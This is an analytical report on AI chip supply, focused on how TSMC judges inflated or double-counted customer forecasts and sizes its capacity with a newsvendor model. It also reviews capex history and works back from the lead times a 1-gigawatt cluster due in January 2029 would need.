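Demand can also look too large even when nobody exaggerates. Suppose a lab needs 1 gigawatt of compute in 2028 and asks three cloud companies for offers. Each plans for the full gigawatt, because the winner would have to deliver all of it. If each passes its plan to a different chip designer, TSMC may receive forecasts for 3 gigawatts. At the rough conversion rate given above for Anthropic's TPUs, the 2 surplus gigawatts would take about 33,000 to 67,000 wafers.

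Designers can duplicate demand in the same way. Nvidia might reserve wafers for GPUs it hopes to supply to a new data center, while Broadcom reserves wafers for custom chips that would be used there instead. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (2026) notes that Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use TSMC's N3 node. If one designer reserves too much N3 capacity, TSMC may therefore be able to give the unused part to another. But if TSMC had built enough capacity for every designer to win the same business, some of it would stay idle.

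Labs' business plans can overlap too. If two labs each expect to win 60% of a market, their plans add up to 120% of it. Wei made a related point in July 2026, when he told analysts that he believed each customer's numbers but that "all the truth together is not a truth". His explanation was that a chief executive's job is to be aggressive.

The amount of double counting isn't public. It should shrink as labs sign contracts, because the losing bidders can then drop their plans. Double counting matters most for capacity several years away, which labs have contracted for least.

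### What happened to chipmakers' own forecasts

Chipmakers are also buyers, and they give forecasts to the companies that make their machines. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) measured what happened to such forecasts by following 3,031 orders from one of the world's largest chipmakers to 78 suppliers between September 1999 and July 2001. The machines cost about $1.4 million on average.

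The chipmaker gave its suppliers forecasts covering two years or more. It could change or cancel these "soft orders" freely, and usually placed a binding order only three to six months before delivery. That was often less time than a supplier needed to build the machine, so to deliver on time, suppliers had to start work on soft orders.

Only 53.2% of the soft orders became firm orders, and the chipmaker canceled the rest. It also moved the requested delivery dates by a total of nearly four months on average.

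Suppliers responded by delivering later. For each month the chipmaker moved an order's date, the expected delivery time rose by about a quarter of a month. Each additional percentage point in its recent cancellation rate added about 1.6 days, and cancellations caused much longer delays when industry demand exceeded supply. The chipmaker also canceled more orders with suppliers that had delivered late. Terwiesch and colleagues interpret this as tit for tat, in which each side punishes the other for behaving badly.

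Some cancellations were not a sign of exaggeration. The chip industry went into a downturn during the study, so the chipmaker may have wanted many of the machines when it forecast them. Whatever the reason for the cancellations, the suppliers had to treat a forecast as having roughly an even chance of becoming a purchase. The study covers only one buyer, which had unusual power over its suppliers.

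Cohen, Ho and colleagues, in *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, estimated that a supplier in this industry behaved as though a cancellation cost it about twice as much as a delay, and holding unsold goods about three times as much as a delay. A supplier with these priorities will start work late, so even a buyer that really needs its machines has to wait.

### The shortage and glut of 2020 to 2023

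Carmakers cut their chip orders in spring 2020, when the pandemic closed factories and showrooms. Chipmakers gave the capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics, which were selling well. Car sales then recovered sooner than expected, and carmakers had to stop assembly lines because they couldn't get the chips they had given up.

As the shortage spread, buyers started to hoard chips. In 2021 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told *Time* that more chips were going into factories than were coming out in products, so someone in the supply chain had to be accumulating them.

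Demand for PCs and phones weakened in 2022, and buyers used up their stocks before ordering more. That August, Nvidia warned that lower expected demand would lead to about $1.3 billion in charges, mainly for inventory. TSMC's revenue fell by about 9% in dollar terms in 2023.

TSMC raised its capex sharply in 2021, partly because of the shortage. It then cut capex slightly in both 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had set off the AI boom. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* argues that this lack of growth in spending caused the later shortage of AI chips, and that TSMC "didn't buy the hype". The glut may also have made TSMC slow to respond to AI demand in 2023, because its 2021 orders for phone and PC chips had turned out to be too high and AI was still a much smaller part of its business.

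In the earlier shortage, carmakers needed mostly older, cheaper chips, which are easy to stockpile. AI accelerators, by contrast, cost tens of thousands of dollars each and lose value quickly as newer models appear, so cloud companies have little reason to keep spares. A glut of AI chips would more likely appear as canceled orders or idle rented machines than as stockpiles.

### Plans that were too low

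Buyers also underestimate their needs. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in autumn 2025 that the company kept building what it thought was an aggressive amount of infrastructure and then finding that it could use more, as Stratechery reported. Amazon, Microsoft and Google described strong demand or tight supply at around the same time, but this is weaker evidence that they underestimated their needs, because a company can also run short when its suppliers can't deliver what it planned for.

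Alphabet sharply raised its capex forecast during 2025, which is further evidence that plans were too low. Labs may also deliberately commit to less compute than they expect to need, as Anthropic does to avoid bills it can't pay. If several labs do this, the total commitments that reach the chip designers will fall short of the demand the labs expect.

An underestimate of demand is hard to correct. Wei said in January 2026 that the year's capital spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. If a cloud company doubles its forecast for next year, TSMC can only try to get more wafers from its existing factories.

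It isn't clear whose mistake caused the present shortage. Wei also said in January that cloud companies had told him they began planning their power supply five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck. If they foresaw their need for power that early, they could have foreseen some of their need for chips too. Either they didn't send TSMC a strong enough signal, or TSMC didn't trust it. Stratechery blames TSMC, but Zuckerberg's remark suggests that at least one large buyer planned for too little.

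### Demand that customers may not be able to pay for

A lab can order compute it really wants and still fail to pay for it. Anthropic's existing commitments average about $117 billion a year from late 2027 through 2030. In the third quarter of 2026, its compute and infrastructure costs were roughly 60% of its revenue. For the commitments to take up the same share, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, nearly three times its rate in late 2026. This is quite possible given how fast its revenue has been growing, but the cloud companies and chip designers have to order most of the hardware before they know whether Anthropic will reach that level.

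Borrowing adds another risk, because higher interest rates can stop the next project even if a lab can pay for its current ones. One extra percentage point of interest on the roughly $35 billion of debt behind Anthropic's TPU systems would cost $350 million a year. TSMC doesn't lend to or invest in its customers' customers, Wei said in July, so it would suffer mainly through lost orders.

Orders for new chips can fall much further than the demand for compute. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 accelerators and plans to have 1,500 next year, so it orders 500. If weaker funding makes it lower the target to 1,250, it orders only 250. Its orders have halved, although its target has fallen by only 17% and its stock of accelerators will still grow by 25%.

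Asian chip shares fell sharply in October 2026, partly because of these worries. Investors were reacting to calls to slow AI development, doubts about how AI companies would finance their investments, and fears of higher interest rates, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. Samsung, SK hynix, Tokyo Electron and Kioxia fell heavily on October 15, the day TSMC reported its results.

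TSMC answered that it saw no sign of slowing demand. It said that demand exceeded supply even after it considered cloud companies' finances, construction and power, and that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. 张 reported that TSMC's shares fell almost 3% in overnight US trading but recovered most of the loss as the company gave more details.

Share prices are evidence of investors' fears rather than customers' orders. TSMC's statement is better evidence about current orders but weaker evidence about funding in 2028. If lenders became more cautious, labs would first sign fewer new contracts, and designers would cut their orders to TSMC only later. In July, Wei himself expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but was "not very sure" whether it would dip along the way.

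A deliberate slowdown in AI development would affect demand differently from a funding problem. A lab like Anthropic uses most of its compute for research and development, so limits on training could remove a large part of its demand while its sales were still growing. The lab might, however, use some of the freed machines to serve customers.

### How large the gap was in 2026

Wei gave the most dramatic estimate at an industry awards ceremony in November 2025, saying that TSMC's advanced capacity was about three times short of what its major customers planned to consume, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says advanced‑node capacity falls ‘about three times short’ of AI demand* (2025). He didn't specify which nodes or which year's plans he meant.

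In July 2026, Robert Sanders, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, told Wei that analysts were assuming a much smaller gap and asked whether it was really larger. Wei said he had no number to share but called it "a very big gap". Six weeks earlier, according to Wang, Wei had called supply "a little bit tight".

| Estimate | What it measures | Share of demand TSMC could meet |
|---|---|---|
| "About three times short" (Wei, November 2025) | Major customers' plans against advanced capacity | About 33%, if demand is three times capacity |
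| 30% to 50% above supply (Sanders, July 2026) | Analysts' assumption about demand for 3-nanometer chips and below | 67% to 77% |
| "A very big gap" (Wei, July 2026) | TSMC's own view, without a number | Unknown |

If TSMC can supply 100 units, customers want 300 by Wei's 2025 estimate and 130 to 150 by the analysts' assumption. We can't use the difference to measure exaggeration, because the estimates cover different dates and perhaps different nodes. But one would expect customers' plans to include inflated orders and double counting, so 300 is probably more than they would actually buy and use. Sanders presented the analysts' range as an assumption, and it may be too low, judging by Wei's answer.

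Even the lower range could mean a severe shortage for AI. SemiAnalysis estimated that AI-related chips would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026. If the same share applied to the newer nodes, and all the unmet demand came from AI, AI customers would receive about 60 of every 100 units produced and want 90 to 110, or 50% to 83% more than they received.

The best evidence of a real shortage in 2026 is that buyers such as Anthropic paid extra for short-term compute. A company doesn't do that to improve its place in a queue. But TSMC can't infer from this spending how many wafers customers will want in 2029, which it needs to know before it builds another factory.

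## How the foundry decides how much to build

TSMC has to decide several years ahead how many wafers per month to plan for at each node, using customer forecasts that it doesn't fully trust. Its managers have described this process in broad terms on earnings calls, but they haven't published the figures behind their decisions.

### From forecasts to a plan

TSMC estimates demand in two ways, which it calls "bottom-up" and "top-down". For the bottom-up estimate, TSMC collects forecasts from chip designers and compares them with what it knows about their products. Customers now start working with TSMC at least two to three years in advance, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC therefore knows early which chips a designer plans to make, on which node and roughly when, but it knows much less about how many the designer will sell.

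TSMC also consults the designers' customers. Wei said in January 2026 that he had spent three to four months talking to customers and all the cloud providers. He asked what they used AI for, looked at their evidence that it was helping their business, and checked their finances, concluding that "they are very rich".

These talks are a useful check because a cloud company's plans already include the accelerators that Nvidia or Broadcom hopes to sell it. But the cloud company also wants TSMC to build more, and it usually loses nothing if the new factory sits idle. So Wei's talks are better evidence that the demand is real than of its size.

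For the top-down estimate, TSMC starts with the growth of the whole market. In January it forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percent a year from 2024 to 2029, or roughly nine- to tenfold in total. It expected its total revenue to grow by almost 25% a year. TSMC can use an estimate like this to spot double counting. If the designers' forecasts add up to more accelerators than the whole market could plausibly buy, some must be too high.

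The top-down estimate can also be wrong. TSMC's January forecast of 25% growth a year would bring its revenue to about $274 billion in 2029. But Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported that TSMC's forecast for 2026 growth rose from close to 30% in January to 44% in October. That would bring 2026 revenue to about $176 billion, and TSMC could then grow by only 16% a year and still reach $274 billion in 2029. The long-term forecast now looks low, though in July Wei would say only that AI growth was "stronger than what we said before". Revenue depends on prices and output as well as demand, so we can't tell from these figures how far TSMC underestimated demand.

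Finally, Wei and his colleagues decide how much of the forecast demand to believe, because, as he said, all the customers' truths together are "not a truth". He didn't say how much TSMC takes off the total, and he admitted that the judgment "might not be correct".

TSMC might build less than its customers ask for because it doubts their forecasts, and also because it is cautious about building factories that could sit idle, which is expensive. Suppose the forecasts add up to 150 units, TSMC thinks customers will need 100, and it builds 92. Of the 58-unit shortfall the customers see, 50 units come from TSMC's doubt and only eight from its caution. Customers can reduce the doubt by giving TSMC better evidence, but this won't reduce the caution unless the evidence also makes demand less uncertain.

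### Inspecting the data centers

TSMC has extended its checks from what customers say to what they are building. In January, Wei said it was looking at the power supply for data centers, including turbines and nuclear plants, and at the supply of racks and cooling systems. By July it was following the progress of individual data centers to make sure its chips would not end up in inventory, according to TSMC's transcript.

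In October, Wei said that the teams TSMC had sent to US sites were getting good results and that the cloud providers were well prepared, according to 张's text of the call. TSMC also accounts for possible shortages of memory and packaging when planning new capacity, according to ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026).

The same article cites a June report that construction had begun on only half of the US data centers due to open in 2026. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wei, since the largest cloud companies may be much better prepared than the average developer. But TSMC hasn't said which sites its teams visited or how many were behind schedule.

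Inspecting data centers is most useful for judging demand for chips that customers will need soon. A data center that is half-built in October 2026 will probably need its accelerators in 2027 or 2028, while a factory that TSMC approves now will mostly supply later data centers, many of which are still empty land. TSMC can't inspect the demand for 2029, but it can use the inspections to check whether a customer's earlier forecasts were realistic and decide how much to trust that customer's forecast for 2029.

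### What TSMC has spent

TSMC's capex shows how much it was willing to risk on its forecasts each year.

| Year | Capex | Change from previous year | Revenue | Capex as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $30.0 billion | +75% | $57 billion | 53% |
| 2022 | $36.3 billion | +21% | $76 billion | 48% |
| 2023 | $30.4 billion | −16% | $69 billion | 44% |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | −2% | $90 billion | 33% |
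| 2025 | $40.9 billion | +37% | $122 billion | 33% |
| 2026 (TSMC's forecasts) | $60–64 billion | +47% to +56% | About $176 billion | 34–36% |

The 2026 budget is more than double what TSMC spent in 2024, but only slightly larger as a share of revenue. In October 2025, Huang, the finance chief, said revenue should grow faster than capex over the next several years, according to The Motley Fool's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). So far, capex has grown slightly faster than revenue.

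TSMC began 2026 with a budget of $52 billion to $56 billion. In April it said it expected to spend close to the top of that range, and in July it raised the range to $60 billion to $64 billion. Analysts had expected $53.6 billion, according to *TSMC postQ* (Qasim and Tyagi, 2026), and the shares fell after the announcement as investors focused on the extra spending and its effect on margins. TSMC did not change the budget in October, even though it raised its revenue forecast again.

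Not all of the July increase will buy extra capacity. Wei said the main reason for it was rising demand, and the second was higher tool prices. If tools and construction had become 10% more expensive since January, $62 billion would buy only what $56 billion would have bought then, just above the original midpoint of $54 billion. Newer nodes also cost more to build for the same number of wafers, which is another reason capex can rise a lot faster than output. Huang said in January that N2 capacity costs "substantially" more to build than the same amount of N3 capacity, and that A14, the generation after N2, will cost more still.

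TSMC hasn't published a budget for 2027. 张 cited analysts' forecasts collected by Bloomberg, which averaged $75 billion and included $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS. TSMC has said only that it will spend significantly more in 2026 to 2028 than the $101 billion it spent in the previous three years. That guidance is easy to meet, since spending $62 billion in 2026 and the average forecast of $75 billion in 2027 would take TSMC past $101 billion before the end of 2027.

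TSMC's pledges to invest in the United States are larger than its annual capex budget, but they are weaker evidence of how many chips there will be in 2029. On December 4, 2026, TSMC added $100 billion to the $265 billion it had already promised (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*). The total of $365 billion is nearly six times its worldwide capex for 2026. When analysts asked in July for a timetable for the previous $100 billion, Wei said that TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, and that the pace would depend on the market and customer demand. TSMC can therefore slow down if demand weakens.

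### Choosing capacity when demand is uncertain

Even with an honest forecast, TSMC would have to decide whether to build for average demand, or for more or less than that. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy newspapers before knowing how many people will want one.

Let Cu be the loss for each unit of demand that the foundry can't supply, and Co the loss for each unit of capacity that stands idle. (The letters stand for "underage" and "overage".) Suppose the foundry is deciding whether to add one more unit of capacity. If demand turns out to be higher than its existing capacity, the extra unit saves it Cu. Otherwise the extra unit is idle and costs it Co. If F is the probability that existing capacity is enough, then:

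expected gain from one more unit = (1 − F) × Cu

expected loss from one more unit = F × Co

The foundry should keep adding capacity as long as the gain is larger than the loss. It should stop when they are equal, which happens when:

F = Cu / (Cu + Co)

Suppose demand follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. If the foundry loses 2 for each missing unit and 3 for each idle one, it should aim for a 2/5, or 40%, chance of meeting all demand. It therefore builds about 92 units, a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean. This minimizes its own expected loss, even though it expects to run short more often than not.

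A chip designer and a cloud company also lose earnings on each missing unit. If they lose 6 between them, the whole supply chain loses 8. For the chain as a whole, the target becomes 8/11, or 73%, and the best capacity is about 118 units. That is 26 more than is best for the foundry alone, even though everyone has the same forecast and nobody has made a mistake.

More certainty about demand would narrow the difference. If the standard deviation were 15 instead of 30, the foundry would build 96 units of capacity, and the best amount for the whole chain would be 109. So inspecting data centers could lead TSMC to build more even if its average forecast stayed the same.

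### Who pays for TSMC's caution

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, made a similar argument in January 2026 without the formula. He called TSMC a "brake" on the AI buildout. In his view, TSMC's caution protects it from idle factories but leaves the hyperscalers at risk of having too few chips. They could lose hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, but the loss is easy to overlook because it never appears in their accounts.

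The example can be used to work out how much each side loses on average.

| | Foundry builds 92 | Foundry builds 118 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting all demand | 40% | 73% |
| Average shortage | 16 units | 5 units |
| Average idle capacity | 9 units | 23 units |
| Foundry's average loss | 58 | 80 |
| Buyers' average loss | 97 | 30 |
| Total average loss | 155 | 110 |

Building 118 units costs the foundry 22 more on average but saves the buyers 67. If the buyers paid the foundry 22 to build the extra capacity, they would still be 45 better off. Thompson is therefore right that a foundry can act sensibly and still build too little for the industry as a whole. He is also right that asking it to build more won't help much, because without some payment it would be taking a loss for the buyers' benefit.

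The result depends on the assumption that buyers lose three times as much as the foundry, which company accounts suggest is plausible. Nvidia earned a gross profit of about $87 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026. TSMC's gross profit from all its customers was about $31 billion in its third quarter. Nvidia's gross profit was 2.8 times TSMC's, even though Nvidia buys only part of TSMC's output. Cloud companies and labs also hope to earn something from the same chips.

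But these are average profits, and the profit from additional chips would probably be lower because a larger supply would push down the price of accelerators and the rent for compute. Also, a customer that one cloud company turns away may find room at another, so the industry loses less than the first company does. If buyers lost only 2 per missing unit instead of 6, the best capacity for the whole chain would be about 105 units, which is still above 92 but by only half as much as with a loss of 6.

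The shortage itself, which Thompson also treats as evidence that TSMC invested too little, is weaker evidence than it looks. In the example, a foundry that built the ideal 118 units would still run short 27% of the time. If demand were 150, it would be 32 units short, and its customers would complain just as much.

Thompson's comparison of growth rates has also become less striking. In January, TSMC planned to increase its capex by about 32%, which he contrasted with the faster growth at the hyperscalers. In July, TSMC raised the planned increase to about 52%. Alphabet still planned much faster growth, roughly doubling its capex in 2026.

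### The case for caution

Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that investing $52 billion to $56 billion carelessly would be "a big disaster" for TSMC. Thompson accepts the reasoning behind this caution. Nearly all of a foundry's costs come from its factories and tools, so its costs hardly fall when customers stop ordering.

Even one factory is a large risk. Each one on the Texas campus that TSMC is considering would cost at least $20 billion, according to *TSMC eyes a multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips* (Stan, 2026). If $16 billion of that went to machines written off over five years and $4 billion to a building written off over 20, TSMC would bear $3.4 billion a year in depreciation for the first five years, whether or not the factory made any chips.

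TSMC could easily afford one such mistake in 2026. Its third-quarter operating profit was about $110 billion at an annual rate, and it had about $126 billion in cash and securities. If it spent the whole 2026 budget on similar factories and all of them stood idle, depreciation would cost about $10.5 billion a year, or a tenth of that profit. It would take several years of overbuilding to cause a disaster. If TSMC spent the $62 billion planned for 2026, then $75 billion in both 2027 and 2028, and had no customers for any of the new capacity, the cost would be about $36 billion a year. The fall in demand would also reduce its profit by leaving some older factories idle.

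TSMC's revenue fell by about a quarter in 2001, after the dot-com boom, and fell again in the glut of 2023. The company had expanded shortly before each drop because demand looked strong.

TSMC's current profits, however, favor building more. Its gross margin in the third quarter of 2026 was about 66%, so a wafer that sold for $100 cost $34 to make. If we treat all of the $34 as a fixed cost, TSMC loses $66 on each wafer it can't supply and $34 on each idle unit of capacity. Its target should be 66%, the same as its gross margin, and it should build about 112 units when it expects demand of 100. If some of the $34 is for materials that an idle factory doesn't use, the target is even higher.

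TSMC may still have good reasons to build less than this. Moving to another foundry takes years, so many customers will wait for wafers that TSMC can't supply this year. If TSMC later recovers half of the sales it misses, the loss per missing wafer falls from $66 to $33, and the target falls to 49%. Idle capacity also gives customers more power to demand lower prices. If each idle unit costs TSMC another $16 in discounts on the wafers it does sell, the target falls further to 40%, as in the original example. These two amounts are guesses, but they show that TSMC's behavior could be sensible even with high margins. Competition would change its decision because customers who could go elsewhere wouldn't wait.

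The risk of idle capacity has probably fallen in recent years, at least for the leading nodes. 张 reported that TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a node once it reached its original target, but has made an exception for N3. Sunny Lin, an analyst at UBS, said in January that a node's revenue used to peak in its second or third year of mass production and can now be higher in its fourth or fifth. Wei explained that new groups of customers keep arriving after the first. TSMC has also been converting N5 tools to make N3 wafers, so capacity it no longer needs for one node doesn't have to stand idle.

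TSMC's utilization, the share of its factory capacity in use, was 96.6% in the second quarter of 2026, about four percentage points above what analysts had expected, according to Qasim and Tyagi. In the example, utilization would average about 91% for the foundry that builds 92 units and 80% for the one that builds 118. A single quarter at 96.6% could just mean that demand was unusually high. If utilization stayed there for years, it would suggest that TSMC was building for less than average demand.

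### Was the low spending of 2023 and 2024 a mistake?

New factories take two to three years to build, so TSMC's spending in 2023 and 2024 largely determined how much new capacity it had by 2026. With hindsight, that spending was too low, but whether it was a mistake depends on what TSMC could have known at the time.

The decision seems reasonable for 2023. TSMC had told investors in 2021 that it would spend $100 billion over three years, and it spent about $97 billion despite the cut at the end. Revenue was falling, and some of its existing lines had spare capacity. In July 2023 it said that AI processors for servers brought in only about 6% of its revenue. The shortage of AI chips that year was mostly a shortage of CoWoS packaging. TSMC was already planning to double its CoWoS capacity, and more wafers would not have helped much until it did.

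In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, Nvidia gave an early sign of the coming demand when it forecast quarterly revenue of $11 billion, more than 50% above what analysts expected. But TSMC had little firm commitment from its customers. In January 2024, Nvidia's obligations to buy supplies and capacity were about $16 billion, compared with $390 billion in supply commitments in November 2026.

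In July 2023, TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI processors would rise by nearly 50% a year for five years. These processors made up 6% of its 2023 revenue, or about $4 billion, so the forecast implied about $9 billion in 2025. AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens" percentage of its 2025 revenue, or roughly $21 billion to $23 billion. The two categories aren't identical, but the forecast was less than half the actual figure.

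This suggests a different explanation from Thompson's. If a foundry correctly expects demand of 100 but builds 92, it is short because of its incentives. But if it expects 100 and demand turns out to be 230, it is short mainly because its forecast was wrong, and even building 118 would have left it far short. Since AI was still a small part of TSMC's business, the error of $12 billion to $14 billion came to about a tenth of its total revenue in 2025. The error was much larger relative to the leading nodes, where AI chips are concentrated.

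The spending in 2024 is harder to defend. TSMC's revenue grew by 30% that year, its AI revenue roughly tripled, and its gross margin was already 56%. All of these were reasons to build more, yet capex fell slightly. Brett Simpson, an analyst at Arete Research, told Wei in January 2026 that TSMC had been short of capacity for its AI customers since 2024. But a year's capex partly pays for tools ordered and buildings started earlier, so TSMC decided some of its 2024 spending in 2023. The 37% increase in 2025 may likewise mean that TSMC changed its mind in 2024. TSMC hasn't published its customers' forecasts from those years, which would largely settle whether it should have spent more.

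Avoiding the cuts would not have been enough to prevent a severe shortage in 2026. If TSMC had kept spending $36.3 billion a year in 2023 and 2024, it would have invested about $12 billion more, less than the price of one of the proposed Texas factories. To prevent the shortage, it would probably have had to increase its spending sharply while its revenue was falling.

After the financial crisis of 2008, TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, more than doubled its capital spending, to about $5.9 billion in 2010, a little under half of that year's revenue. The new capacity was ready for the smartphone boom. Doubling capital spending from its 2022 level would have cost about $73 billion, more than TSMC's revenue in 2023.

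## Counting back from the date the chips are needed

Suppose a lab needs a new 1-gigawatt cluster running on January 1, 2029. Counting back from that date gives the last day each company in the chain could make its decision. By December 2026, it was too late to start building a chip factory for this cluster.

### The calendar

Companies seldom publish how long the last steps take, so the calendar uses assumed round numbers for them, which add up to 10 months from starting the last wafers to running the cluster. The times for factories, chip designs and nodes come from TSMC, and the calendar subtracts them from March 1, 2028, when the last wafers have to start.

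| Step | Time needed | Latest start | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the racks and connect the cluster | 2 months | November 1, 2028 | Assumption |
| Assemble, test and ship the racks | 2 months | September 1, 2028 | Assumption |
| Package and test the accelerators | 2 months | July 1, 2028 | Assumption |
| Process the wafers | 4 months | March 1, 2028 | Assumption |
| Book the wafers | 1 year ahead | March 1, 2027 | Assumption |
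| Install tools in a finished factory building and start production | 18 to 20 months | July to September 2026 | TSMC's second Arizona factory |
| Build a factory, including its tools | 2 to 3 years | March 2025 to March 2026 | Wei, January 2026 |
| Design a chip on a new node and raise its output | 3 to 5 years | March 2023 to March 2025 | Wei, January 2026 |
| Develop a node, build capacity for it and raise output | 5 to 7 years | March 2021 to March 2023 | Wei, July 2026 |

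The figure for chip design combines two of Wei's estimates in TSMC's January transcript. He said designers need two to three years to make full use of an advanced technology, and another one to two years to raise output after a product wins approval. He was explaining why a rival foundry would need a long time to take TSMC's customers, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty. A designer making a new version of a chip on a node it already knows should need less time.

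The estimate of how long it takes to install tools comes from TSMC's second factory in Arizona. TSMC had finished the building by mid-January 2026, was still installing tools in October and expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027. The time from finished building to volume production is therefore about 18 to 20 months, or longer if the building was ready before January. TSMC may be faster in Taiwan, where most of its factories and engineers are.

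TSMC's accounts allow a rough check on the four months for wafers. At the end of September 2026, its inventory equaled 82 days of costs, according to 张's text of the October call. Wafers in production are about half finished on average, so if the inventory were all unfinished wafers and their costs built up evenly, each wafer would spend about 164 days in production, or a little over five months. The real average is shorter because the inventory also includes materials and finished chips, but leading-edge wafers take longer than older ones. Four months is plausible, but so are three and five.

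The 10-month total could also be wrong. If the four assumed steps took only seven months, the last wafers could start on June 1, 2028, and TSMC would have had to approve the factory between June 2025 and June 2026. If they took 13 months, TSMC would have had to approve it between December 2024 and December 2025. Either way, the deadline had passed by December 2026.

A factory that TSMC approved in December 2026 would start production between December 2028 and December 2029, and its first chips would be running in a cluster between October 2029 and October 2030. If TSMC already had an empty building and needed only the 18 to 20 months for tools, the first chips could be running between April and June 2029, which would still be at least three months late.

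The next deadline is for booking the wafers. TSMC doesn't publish how far ahead its production lines are full, so the one year in the table is a guess. If that guess is about right, the lab has to sign with a cloud company and the cloud company has to order from a chip designer by early 2027.

Anthropic's April 2026 order for 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity, which starts to arrive in 2027, also came too late for TSMC to build a new factory for the first chips. Even the last day of 2027 is less than 21 months after the announcement, so TSMC has to make those chips in factories it had already started to build based on forecasts.

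### Which steps can overlap

The dates in the table apply to the last batch of chips. A cluster of this size needs about 17,000 to 33,000 wafers, at the rough conversion rate used above for Anthropic's TPUs. If TSMC made 5,000 a month for the cluster, production would take about three to seven months, and TSMC would have to start the first wafers between August and November 2027. The cloud company could install the first racks while TSMC was still processing the last wafers. A lab that can use part of a cluster therefore gets some of its compute months early.

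Companies can also build the data center and make the memory chips without waiting for the wafers, but the memory has to arrive by July 2028, and the building and its power have to be ready by November.

TSMC also builds its factories while its customers design their chips. Doing one after the other would take at least five years. Overlapping them saves years, but TSMC has to commit money before it knows how well the chips will sell.

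TSMC can even start a building before it has chosen a node. In January 2026 it had already begun building its second factory in Japan, but said the technology would depend on customers' needs and market conditions. By April it had chosen N3, according to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Most of a leading-edge factory's cost is in its tools, so a building without them is a fairly cheap way to keep an early production date possible.

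Other steps have to wait for earlier ones to finish. A factory adds the layers of a chip in a fixed order, and the packaging line can't join a processor to its memory until it has both.

### When new capacity arrives

Because a factory takes two to three years to build, TSMC's 2026 spending adds almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. Wei said in January that TSMC expected to increase capacity significantly in 2028 and 2029, and that he hoped the gap between supply and demand would narrow then.

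The 2029 cluster would benefit from only a small part of this increase, because its last wafers have to start in March 2028 and most of what the 2026 budget buys will start production after that. The $8 billion that TSMC added to the budget in July 2026 could help the cluster mainly by paying for tools in buildings already under construction.

TSMC has given dates for several additions.

| Volume production begins | Addition | Use for a cluster due on January 1, 2029 |
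|---|---|---|
| First half of 2027 | New N3 factory in Tainan, Taiwan | Has at least eight months to raise output first |
| Third quarter of 2027 | N3 in the second Arizona factory | Has five to eight months to raise output first |
| During 2027 | Annual capacity for the N2 family more than doubles | Available to chips designed for N2 |
| First half of 2028 | Another new N3 factory in Tainan | Little or none |
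| 2028 | N3 in the second factory in Japan | Little or none |
| 2028 | First production of A14, the node after N2 | Probably none |

张's text of the October call matches AlphaSense's English summary of it, *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, on every date in the table that both give. In both, N2 capacity will more than double, while 黃 (2026) reported in *台積電法說》全年營收成長上修至44%！AI需求、2奈米擴產與毛利率展望 8要點一次看* that it would only double.

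Full output comes long after volume production starts. N2 reached volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025, but it made up no visible share of TSMC's wafer revenue in the following quarter. Its share was 3% in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third. If the second new Tainan factory follows a similar path, it will supply very little by March 2028, even if it opens in January.

The doubling of N2 capacity also starts from a small base, because production was still starting up for much of 2026. In the third quarter, N3 brought in about four times as much revenue as N2. Increasing N3 output by about 25% would therefore have added as much revenue as doubling N2 output, and probably more wafers, since N2 wafers cost more.

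TSMC doesn't publish how many wafers each new factory will make, so nobody outside the company can turn this list into a number of accelerators. A factory that made 20,000 wafers a month would need one to two months of its entire output to supply 1 gigawatt. Phones and other products will also use some of the new capacity.

The list is probably incomplete. TSMC said in October that it was building nearly 20 factories: 13 in Taiwan, for leading-edge chips and packaging, and five or six abroad. Most have no public opening date.

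TSMC's announcements also come late in the process. It announced the first new Tainan factory in April 2026, at most 15 months before production was due to begin, and the second in October 2026, at most 21 months before. Both periods are shorter than Wei's minimum of two years. TSMC had probably started work before it told investors, or could use a site or building that it had prepared for something else. Someone who counts two to three years from an announcement may therefore expect the chips later than they will arrive. But a factory that TSMC hasn't mentioned by early 2027 is unlikely to help the 2029 cluster.

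### What a wrong forecast costs

A long lead time turns a modest mistake about growth into a large shortage. Suppose demand and capacity are both 100 today. Demand grows at a yearly rate d, but the foundry has planned for a rate f, and new capacity takes L years. After L years:

demand = 100 × (1 + d)^L

capacity = 100 × (1 + f)^L

Dividing one by the other gives:

demand ÷ capacity = ((1 + d) ÷ (1 + f))^L

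If demand grows by 60% a year, but the foundry planned for 30% and needs three years to build a factory, then after those three years customers will want 86% more chips than it can make, because (1.6 ÷ 1.3)³ is about 1.86.

| Lead time | Demand | Capacity | Demand ÷ capacity | Share of demand met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 126 | 114 | 1.11 | 90% |
| 1 year | 160 | 130 | 1.23 | 81% |
| 2 years | 256 | 169 | 1.51 | 66% |
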